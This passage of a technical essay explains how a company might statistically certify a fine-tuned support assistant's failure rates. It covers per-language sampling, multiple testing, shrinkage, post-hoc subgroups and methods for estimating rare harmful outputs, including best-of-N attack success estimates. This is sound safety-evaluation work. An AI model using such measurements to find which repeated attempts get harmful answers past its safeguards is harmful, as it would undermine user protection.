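The part in square brackets is a weighted geometric mean of the languages' pass rates. A geometric mean is never larger than the matching arithmetic mean, which here is Σ w_h(1 − p_h), or 1 − p. The chance of a clean test is therefore at most (1 − p)^n, and it reaches that maximum when all languages have the same failure rate. The company can't rule that case out, so the upper bound is still 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or 0.99 percent for 300 prompts. When the rates differ, stratifying helps only slightly, lowering the chance that the model with one bad language passes from 22 percent to 21 percent.

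The bounds for individual languages depend heavily on how the company divides the prompts among them. Hait derives a rule that minimises the traffic-weighted sum of the groups' error margins. If no answers fail, a language's bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is its number of prompts, so the rule makes each language's sample proportional to the square root of its traffic. The table compares this rule with equal allocation and allocation proportional to traffic, and gives the upper bound on each language's failure rate if all 300 answers pass.

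| Share of traffic | Proportional | Square root | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 180 prompts, 1.7% | 117 prompts, 2.5% | 60 prompts, 4.9% |
| 20% | 60 prompts, 4.9% | 67 prompts, 4.4% | 60 prompts, 4.9% |
| 10% | 30 prompts, 9.5% | 48 prompts, 6.1% | 60 prompts, 4.9% |
| 5% (each of two) | 15 prompts, 18% | 34 prompts, 8.4% | 60 prompts, 4.9% |
| All traffic | 0.99% | 1.5% | 2.9% |

Testing the same number of prompts in each language lowers the upper bound on the failure rate for the smallest languages from 18 to 5 percent, but it triples the overall bound. In the worst case, all the failures are in the largest language, which has a 60 percent share. Sixty prompts without a failure in that language still allow a failure rate of 4.9 percent there, so the overall rate could be as high as 2.9 percent.

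The company could avoid this trade-off with 120 more prompts by keeping the proportional sample of 300 and topping up the three smallest languages to 60 prompts each. If all 420 answers pass, the bound is 4.9 percent or lower for every language and still 0.99 percent overall. But 4.9 percent is well above the threshold, and certifying a language at 1 percent takes 299 passing answers in that language, however small it is.

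### Releasing all five languages or only those that pass

Each language's bound has its own 5 percent risk of being too low. Whether these five risks add up depends on how the company uses the results.

If the company will release the assistant only when all five languages pass, it can test each language on 299 prompts, or 1,495 in total, without correcting for multiple tests. An unacceptable model would have to pass the test it is most likely to fail, just as it would when the company requires separate tests on customer messages and attacks. Hait calls this an intersection–union test and credits it to a 1982 paper by Berger.

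This rule rejects many good models. A model that fails on 0.1 percent of messages in every language passes all five tests only 22 percent of the time. Allowing one failure in 473 prompts per language raises that to 65 percent, but requires 2,365 prompts in total.

If the company instead launches in whichever languages pass, the risks add up. If the model fails on exactly 1 percent of messages in every language, there is a 22 percent chance that at least one language passes its 299 prompts. To be 95 percent confident in all its announcements together, the company can divide the 5 percent risk equally among the five languages, which raises the requirement to 459 clean prompts per language, or 2,295 in total.

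The company can use fewer prompts if it ranks its languages before the test. It tests them in that order on 299 prompts each, announces each one that passes, and stops at the first one that does not. It can announce an unacceptable language only if the first unacceptable one in the order passes, which has at most a 5 percent chance of happening. However, one unlucky failure in English would block the other four languages.

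| Plan | Prompts if all pass | Average number of languages certified, if each fails on 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Release only if all five pass | 1,495 | 1.1 |
| Fixed order, stop at the first that does not pass | 1,495 | 2.2 |
| Announce whichever pass | 2,295 | 3.2 |

For a customer who writes only in Portuguese, 299 Portuguese prompts without a failure are enough, provided the company would have published the Portuguese result even if there had been failures.

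### Monitoring the average or every group

The number of examples needed for separate guarantees grows quickly when there are many groups and the team wants to check results continuously. Hait measured this growth by replaying two language models' recorded answers to exam questions in 57 subjects. The aim was to use confidence sequences to show which model was better on average.

Drawing questions from the whole exam and keeping one confidence sequence took a median of 305 questions. Keeping a sequence for every subject and adding up their widths took between 23,985 and 30,385 questions, depending on how the subjects were weighted. These figures are for the best allocation Hait tried in each case.

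The comparison overstates how many extra questions stratifying requires. Hait acknowledges that adding up 57 intervals is deliberately conservative, and that better ways of combining strata exist when only the average matters. The extra questions allow a valid statement about each subject, which the single sequence cannot provide.

Hait also tested a compromise in which the team lists several possible mixes of subjects in advance and shows that one model is better under all of them. For three fairly similar mixes, this took a median of 285 questions, compared with 185 to 205 for a single mix. Hait checked for results more often in these runs and tested for a difference in only one direction, so they needed fewer questions than the 305 above. The company could use this approach to cover several forecasts of next year's traffic, but it still wouldn't have a result for any individual language.

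Suppose the company labels 50 random live messages a day and uses the betting test with a 90 percent stake, which needs 332 passes without a failure. It could certify the overall rate within a week. A language with 5 percent of traffic would supply only two or three of those messages a day, so certifying it would take more than four months. If the company labeled ten messages a day in each language, it could certify every language in 34 days.

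### What small groups can borrow from large ones

Partial pooling tries to avoid this cost by using results from all groups to estimate each one. A common version assumes that the groups' failure rates come from a shared beta distribution with mean μ and a concentration ν, which is larger when the groups are more alike. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this model for a language model's reliability in different subject areas. After k_h failures in n_h prompts, the estimate for group h is

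(μ × ν + k_h) / (ν + n_h)

So each group's failure rate is estimated as if the group had ν extra prompts with the average failure rate. The fewer real prompts a group has, the further its estimate moves toward the average, an effect called shrinkage.

In a hierarchical Bayesian model, μ and ν have their own priors. An empirical Bayes method instead estimates the shared distribution from the data. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested an empirical Bayes method on benchmarks with 40 to more than 200 groups. They combined each group's observed accuracy with a prediction based on the other groups, and gave the prediction more weight when the observed accuracy was less precise. The average squared error was about 30 percent lower than with the observed accuracies alone, and the confidence intervals were about 20 percent narrower.

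Both improvements are averages over all groups, so they do not guarantee a good estimate for the worst one. The method also needs an estimate of each group's variance, and the usual formula again gives zero for a group with no failures. After fifteen prompts without a failure, the method would treat the group's observed failure rate of zero as exact and would not use data from other groups to adjust it.

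In a drug trial, shrinkage can help identify a group of patients that the drug does not help. Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, simulated trials with several groups of patients. Every shrinkage method they tried had a lower squared error than estimating each group separately, and was better at identifying such a group. Small groups often produce extreme results by chance, and shrinkage keeps these chance results from dominating the list of suspect groups. The company could similarly use shrunken estimates to decide which language to test next.

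Using them to certify a language is much riskier. Suppose the company sets μ to 1 percent and ν to 100. If all 15 answers in a small language pass, its upper bound is 2.6 percent, compared with 18 percent from its own results alone. But if the language's true failure rate is 10 percent, the upper bound calculated this way will be below 10 percent unless at least six of the 15 answers fail, which happens only 0.2 percent of the time. The supposedly 95 percent bound is therefore wrong 99.8 percent of the time for the kind of language the company needs to find. The choice of ν causes this, because it gives any language only about a 3 in 100,000 chance of having a failure rate that high.

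*Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024) likewise predicts more bias in groups that differ from the average. A hierarchical model can reduce this bias by estimating from the data how much groups differ. In the simulations of *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning* (2025), a hierarchical prior kept 95 percent intervals accurate whether the differences between groups were small or large, while priors that assumed small differences did badly when the differences were large. But Wolbers and colleagues warn that two to five groups provide little information about how much groups differ. The company has five languages and expects almost no failures, so its prior would largely determine the answer. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach* allows for this by using a range of priors instead of one.

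Partial pooling also assumes that the groups are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the data, the team has no reason to expect a higher failure rate in one group than in another. That assumption is doubtful for a company that fine-tuned its assistant mostly on English. The opposite changes in English and Hindi are another reason not to treat results in one language as evidence about another.

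Partial pooling is better suited to *DEPART* (2026), which uses a hierarchical model to study differences between languages across many models and benchmarks. Many of its combinations of language and benchmark have only one result. Because the aim is to measure how much languages differ in general, an error in one language matters less than it would in a release decision.

### Groups noticed after the test

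People often find a group by reading the failures. Suppose three of the company's 300 answers fail, and an engineer notices that two of the three customer messages were about gift cards, a topic with 15 prompts. If the three failures were placed at random, the chance that two or more would land in a single topic of that size, named in advance, is only 0.7 percent. But if the company has 20 such topics, the chance that at least one of them gets two or more failures is 14 percent. If the engineer also checks four other unrelated groupings, each with 20 groups, the chance of finding such a cluster somewhere is about 50 percent.

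*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) describes choosing which groups to test after seeing the results as a form of HARKing, or "hypothesizing after the results are known". Its software, mainly for medical imaging models, tests every group above a minimum size and applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction for the number of tests. To limit that number, it compares each group with its opposite instead of with every other group.

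When a group combines several attributes, the software compares it with the opposite group, which differs on all of them. It would compare women under 25 with men aged 25 or over, and leave out older women and younger men. Similarly, the company would be comparing Portuguese messages about gift cards with non-Portuguese messages about everything else. If the failure rates differed, the company would not know whether the language, the topic or the combination was responsible.

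A difference between groups can also come from a shared cut-off. In one of Sutariya and Petersen's case studies, a model classified chest X-rays by whether they showed disease. The share of sick patients it correctly kept out of the "no finding" category differed between racial groups, but its ability to rank healthy and sick patients did not differ significantly. The same cut-off had different effects in each group. A guard that uses one cut-off for all five languages could have the same problem.

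The safest way to check a suspicion is to draw new prompts, and Hait also recommends keeping exploration separate from confirmation. The company could draw 60 new messages about gift cards. The chance of three or more failures would be only 2 percent if the failure rate on such messages were 1 percent, but 95 percent if it were 10 percent. Sixty prompts are therefore enough to confirm a serious problem, but showing that the failure rate is below 1 percent would still take 299 prompts with no failures.

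Combining attributes soon leaves too few prompts per group. Five languages, four topics and three types of customer make 60 combinations. With 300 prompts, each combination gets five on average, and five clean answers give an upper bound of 45 percent on the failure rate. Certifying every combination separately would take 17,940 prompts.

A clean overall test does provide a weak bound for every group at once, including groups that someone thinks of later. A group with a share w of the traffic and a failure rate p_g adds w × p_g to the overall rate, so if U is the overall upper bound,

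p_g ≤ U/w

After 300 clean random prompts, the company can be 95 percent confident that no group with at least 5 percent of traffic has a failure rate above 19.9 percent. It doesn't need to correct for the number of groups, because the limits for all of them follow from the same bound on the overall failure rate. Lowering the 19.9 percent limit to 1 percent requires an overall bound of 0.05 percent, or 5,990 clean prompts. Even then, the assistant could fail on half the messages in a group with 0.1 percent of traffic.

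## Failures too rare to appear in a small test

A 1 percent threshold is far too loose for some kinds of failure. If the assistant might encourage a customer to self-harm, the company may want a threshold of 0.001 percent, which still allows one such answer every ten days at 10,000 messages a day. Engineers call this "five nines", because 99.999 percent of answers pass. At three nines (99.9 percent), the company would have ten failures a day. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, argue that near-perfect benchmark scores hide the difference between these two levels.

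By the zero-failure formula, a direct test needs about 3/p0 prompts without a failure, or roughly 300,000 at this threshold, which is a month of traffic. Even tests much larger than the company's fall short. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no failures of one kind in 2,800 runs. The upper bound on the rate of that failure is still 0.11 percent, about a hundred times the company's threshold.

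A team can manage with fewer examples only by assuming something it would otherwise have to measure.

| Route | Assumption in place of data |
|---|---|
| Sample from a model that fails more often, and reweight | That model produces every important kind of failure |
| Extrapolate from an exaggerated version of the model | The failure rate keeps changing at the same relative pace |
| Extrapolate to more prompts | The riskiest prompts in the test belong to the same pattern as the riskier ones in use |
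| Extrapolate to more attempts | Failure probabilities vary between prompts in a known way |
| Restrict where failures can happen | They really are impossible everywhere else |

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling collects answers from an altered model and weights them to recover the original model's failure rate. The weighting works as it did for suspicious messages in active selection, but here the team changes how the model answers instead of which prompts it gets. With M answers from the altered model, the estimate is

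(1/M) × Σ (over the failing answers) P_original(answer) / P_altered(answer)

Suppose the assistant reveals a home address in 1 of every 10,000 answers to a particular message, and an altered version does so in 20 percent of its answers, in the same words. Each leak from the altered version then counts as 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, of a failure. If the company finds 100 leaks in 500 answers from the altered version, it estimates a rate of 100 × 0.0005/500, or 0.01 percent, which matches the original's true rate. Five hundred answers from the original would contain no leak 95 percent of the time, and the company would need about 1.25 million of them to match the precision of the weighted estimate.

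The method becomes unreliable when the two versions fail in different ways. Suppose the original also reveals a phone number three times in 10,000, but the altered version does so only once in 10,000. The original's true failure rate is then 0.04 percent. There is a 95 percent chance that the company's 500 answers will contain no phone number, in which case it will estimate about 0.01 percent, a quarter of the true rate. If one phone number does appear, it counts as three failures, and the estimate jumps to 0.61 percent, 15 times too high. These errors would average out over many repetitions of the test, but the company runs it only once.

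In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to harmful requests. They shifted each model's internal activations and tuned the altered version to stay close to the original. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers per request but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 were enough to estimate rates near 0.01 percent.

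They also found that many requests occasionally get a harmful answer. With randomness turned off, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with randomness on, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. Some of these could be judging errors, since a judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63 percent of requests. But the same judge flagged Olmo-3-7B's answers to only 17.9 percent of requests, so it must have wrongly flagged fewer than one in 10,000 of that model's safe answers.

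The team can infer little about similar prompts from an accurate rate for one prompt. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests without trying to make them more effective, some rates changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate rose from about one in 7 million to one in 700.

### Extrapolating along the change made by fine-tuning

A team that has just fine-tuned a model already has what it needs to make an altered version using ALE, a method from Reichherzer and colleagues that exaggerates or reverses the change made by fine-tuning. They built ALE for safety training that makes a failure rarer. In their main example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write code that compares two secrets in constant time. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information about the secrets.

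The first step makes failures more common. Whenever a model writes, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of one. ALE replaces these probabilities with

log p_α = log p_before + α × (log p_before − log p_after) − constant

where the constant makes them add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and 0 gives the base model. Positive values continue past the base model, away from the fine-tuned one. Suppose the model has two options at some point and picks the unsafe one 1 percent of the time before fine-tuning and 0.1 percent after. Each step in α multiplies the odds of the unsafe option by about ten, so the model picks it 9 percent of the time at α = 1 and 51 percent at α = 2.

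The second step chooses the value of α at which to measure failures. As α rises, the failure rate tends to grow by a constant factor per step until it levels off near 100 percent. The best place to measure is just before it levels off, where failures are frequent but growth is still steady. ALE finds this place without labels by sampling answers at many values of α and calculating their KL divergence from the base model, which is the average log ratio of an answer's probability at that α to its probability under the base model. If answers differed only in whether they failed, the divergence would level off at minus the natural logarithm of the base model's failure rate, which is 9.2 for a rate of 0.01 percent. Real answers also change in other ways, so ALE uses the divergence to choose α but not to estimate the failure rate.

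In the third step, the team labels 1,024 new answers at the chosen α. In the main example, α was 4.5 and 124 answers failed, or 12 percent. To work back to the real models, ALE also needs the growth rate at that point. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, so its relative growth is the average relative growth of those answers, weighted by how likely each one is. A random sample of failures already has this weighting. ALE therefore uses the token probabilities to calculate how quickly each sampled failure becomes more likely as α rises, and takes the average, s. The estimated failure rate at any other value β is

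0.12 × e^((β − 4.5) × s)

If s were 1.5, the estimated rate would be 0.014 percent for the base model and 0.003 percent for the fine-tuned one. At this distance, a small error in s changes the estimate a lot. If s were actually 1.65, the fine-tuned model's rate would be 0.0014 percent, less than half the estimate.

Reichherzer and colleagues checked ALE against direct counts for 41 failure rates, 29 from one-line code completions and 12 from longer functions. ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of the rates, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.4. The method worked for rates down to about 0.001 percent. Each measurement took about 1,000 labelled answers and typically another 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled ones, while counting the two rates in the main example directly took roughly 350,000 answers.

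Importance sampling did better on the one-line completions, where the failures took a single form. A version that used the selection rule of Angell and colleagues was typically off by a factor of 1.19, against 1.36 for ALE, but needed about four times as many labels. On the longer functions, the altered model sometimes produced few of the failures that mattered, as with the phone numbers. Reweighting ALE's own labelled answers then gave one estimate that was 77 times too low and another that was 11 times too high, while ALE was within a factor of 1.4 for both rates.

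These results are promising, but they don't show that ALE can certify a model. All 41 rates came from one 8-billion-parameter model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. Each had at least five directly counted failures, so the method's accuracy on rates too low to count is unknown. In one further case, ALE gave no estimate because of a rule that withholds estimates when more than half of the labelled answers fail. Without this rule, its two estimates would have been 11 and 71 times too high. Reichherzer and colleagues added the rule only after collecting the direct counts for that case.

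ALE also has no equivalent of the 5 percent limit on false certification. To bound ALE's error, a team would have to know how much the growth rate changes between the measuring point and the real model, and it can't learn this from answers at a single point. If ALE gave an estimated failure rate of 0.0005 percent, the company could not state the probability that the true rate was above 0.001 percent.

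Some of the labels were also misleading. For two versions of the model on one coding task, all 13 directly counted failures used the safe function and failed the security test only because the code did not catch an error, which was not the flaw the test was meant to find. An estimate can closely match such a count and still be wrong about how often the model writes code with that flaw.

### When fine-tuning makes failures more common

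The company worries about the opposite, that harmless training data has made the assistant less safe. It could reverse the sign in ALE's formula, so that larger values of α exaggerate the fine-tuning instead of undoing it. Reichherzer and colleagues did this with three versions of Qwen3-8B that they had trained towards the insecure code. As α increased, the failure rates rose much as they did for the safely trained versions. But the 41 accuracy checks involved only models trained towards the secure behaviour.

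There is also less reason to expect failures to become steadily more likely as α rises in the company's case. Training a model on insecure code makes it more likely to write insecure code. Training it on refund messages mostly changes how it writes about refunds, so exaggerating the change might produce very odd refund messages before it produces a leak. ALE gives no estimate if fewer than two labelled answers fail, or if the sampled failures do not become more likely as α rises. Even a positive growth rate would not be enough, because fine-tuning could have introduced a second kind of failure that does not become more likely as α rises.

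An alternative, logit-path extrapolation, starts from a separate, less safe variant of the model. The team labels answers at several points between that variant and the model being assessed, fits a line to the logarithms of the failure rates, and extends the line to the assessed model. This method doesn't rely on the direction of the company's own training, but the less safe variant might lack a failure that the training introduced. When Reichherzer and colleagues fitted such a line along their own path, using as many labels as ALE, its estimates were typically off by a factor of 2.11, compared with 1.35 for ALE on the same 32 rates.

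The company can run any of these methods because it has the weights of both models. They all work best when a failure is an unlikely answer to a prompt the company already has. If the assistant fails every time on one prompt in 100,000, a random sample of 300 prompts has only a 0.3 percent chance of including such a prompt. If the sample doesn't include one, measuring those 300 prompts more precisely would not reveal the problem.

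### When the prompt itself is rare

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a small model would choose a particular next token. They drew random inputs from simple distributions, such as strings of Python code fragments. They used 4.3 billion inputs to measure the true rates, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, but each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

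Importance sampling over inputs gave the best estimates. It favoured inputs that made the token more likely, then reweighted the results. The other main approach, activation extrapolation, does not need to find any input that produces the token. One version splits each of the model's internal states into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,536 states into about 4 billion artificial ones. This assumes that the two parts vary independently. Both approaches beat direct sampling, but the models had at most four layers, and the estimates required an exact formula for the input distribution, which the company does not have for its customers' messages.

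Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, and so estimates their rate as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates before scoring them, but the adjustment used the true rates, which a real team would not know. Parulekar and Liu used a score that also works for zeros, and found that the best method depends on how heavily each kind of error is penalized. Their own method often did best when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates were penalized heavily, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate. For a release decision, the company would probably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

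The method is a form of splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If a tenth of prompts reach the first level of severity, a tenth of those reach the second, and so on, then one prompt in 100,000 reaches the fifth. At each level, the method keeps the most severe cases and generates variations on them, so it doesn't rely on the rare event happening by chance.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used splitting on 12 models, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations. Splitting needs no access to the weights, but it does need a severity score that rises gradually. They measured the length and repetitiveness of answers, which are easy to score this way. A leaked address is harder to score, because most safe answers are not partway to a leak. Their prompts were artificial strings of tokens, and they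 warn readers not to treat the results as rates in real use.

### Extrapolating to more prompts and more attempts

A different approach starts from ordinary prompts and predicts what a larger number of them would reveal. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability of a bad answer to each prompt, which may be tiny but not zero, and then examined how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. In their model, every tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor.

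Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it does so with each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a probability of 10^(−2.67), or 0.2 percent, and the riskiest of 100,000 will have 10^(−1.78), or 1.7 percent. In practice, Jones and colleagues fitted the pattern to the ten riskiest prompts in each test.

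When 900 prompts were used to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the test sizes, 72 percent were within a factor of ten and 34 percent were too low. Most of these experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one specified harmful text, which is quick to calculate but misses other harmful answers. The experiments also assumed that future prompts would come from the same population as the test prompts.

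Even without a change in traffic, the forecast can be too low. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that it usually errs on the high side, but this safety margin can disappear when the test misses a small group of very risky prompts. Suppose such a group makes up 0.1 percent of the company's messages. Customers send about ten of these a day, but a random sample of 300 messages contains none of them 74 percent of the time. When the sample misses the group, the riskiest prompts in the test come from other groups, and the pattern fitted to them may not apply to the missing one.

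A customer can also send the same prompt many times. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict how many harmful requests would succeed at least once in N attempts. They assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a beta distribution. For large N, the share of requests that never succeed then shrinks in proportion to N^(−a), where a is one of the distribution's two parameters. After n attempts per request, the prediction for N attempts is

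1 − (1 − share that succeeded within n) × (n/N)^a

If 60 percent of requests succeeded within 100 attempts and a is 0.3, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or 80 percent. In tests on two models, predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which assumes that a request that never succeeded in the sample never will, was off by 12.04 points.

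The "100 samples" behind these predictions are 100 attempts at each of 159 requests, or 15,900 labelled answers. The success rates were also high, between 72 and 100 percent after 1,000 attempts. If the company tried its 300 prompts 100 times each and saw no failure, it could not estimate *a*, and the formula would predict that no number of attempts could succeed.

### Restricting where failures can happen

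The remaining method reduces the sample without extrapolating. If a failure can occur only in a small part of the traffic, the company needs to sample just that part. Let w be that part's share of all messages and p_in the failure rate within it. The overall failure rate is then w × p_in, so multiplying an upper bound on p_in by w gives an upper bound on the overall rate.

Suppose the failure is revealing one customer's data to another. The engineers change the order database so that it gives the assistant only the logged-in customer's records, except for gift orders, where the assistant also needs the recipient's record. Messages about gift orders make up 2 percent of the total, or 200 a day. On the other 98 percent, the assistant cannot leak another customer's record because it never receives one.

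To show that leaks occur in less than 0.01 percent of all messages, the company now has to show that they occur in less than 0.5 percent of gift-order messages. That takes 598 random gift-order messages without a leak, instead of 29,956 messages from all traffic. The table gives the number of clean prompts needed for other shares.

| Share of messages where a leak is possible | Clean prompts for an overall rate below 0.01% | Clean prompts for an overall rate below 0.001% |
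|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| 10% | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 2% | 598 | 5,990 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 29 | 299 |

Ray and Thakkar's tool reduces the number of runs needed to test conventional software in the same way. In their example, one random run from the inputs the proof doesn't cover is equivalent to about 176 random runs from all inputs. They divide the uncertainty in the result into a sampling part, which shrinks with more runs, and the share of inputs that neither proof nor sampling has covered. Their tool requires a deterministic program and a known input distribution. The company can't meet these conditions for the language model, but it only needs a proof about the database rule, which is ordinary code.

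The uncovered share can easily make up most of the bound. Suppose the company instead used a classifier to recognise gift orders, gave the assistant the recipient's record whenever one was involved, and tested only the messages the classifier recognised. If the classifier missed one gift order in 20, 0.1 percent of all messages would carry the risk but fall outside the tested population. The company would have to assume that all of them could leak, which would raise its bound from 0.01 percent to about 0.11 percent. More tests on recognised gift orders could not lower it below 0.1 percent.

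The database rule also has gaps that need checking. If the fine-tuning data contained real customer records, the assistant could have memorised them and might repeat them in reply to any message. A fault that mixed up two customers' conversations would also invalidate the argument. The share of gift orders may rise before Christmas, though the company can count these messages exactly and pass any above 200 a day to its staff. The rule also covers only leaks of customer data, and the assistant could encourage self-harm without access to any customer's record.
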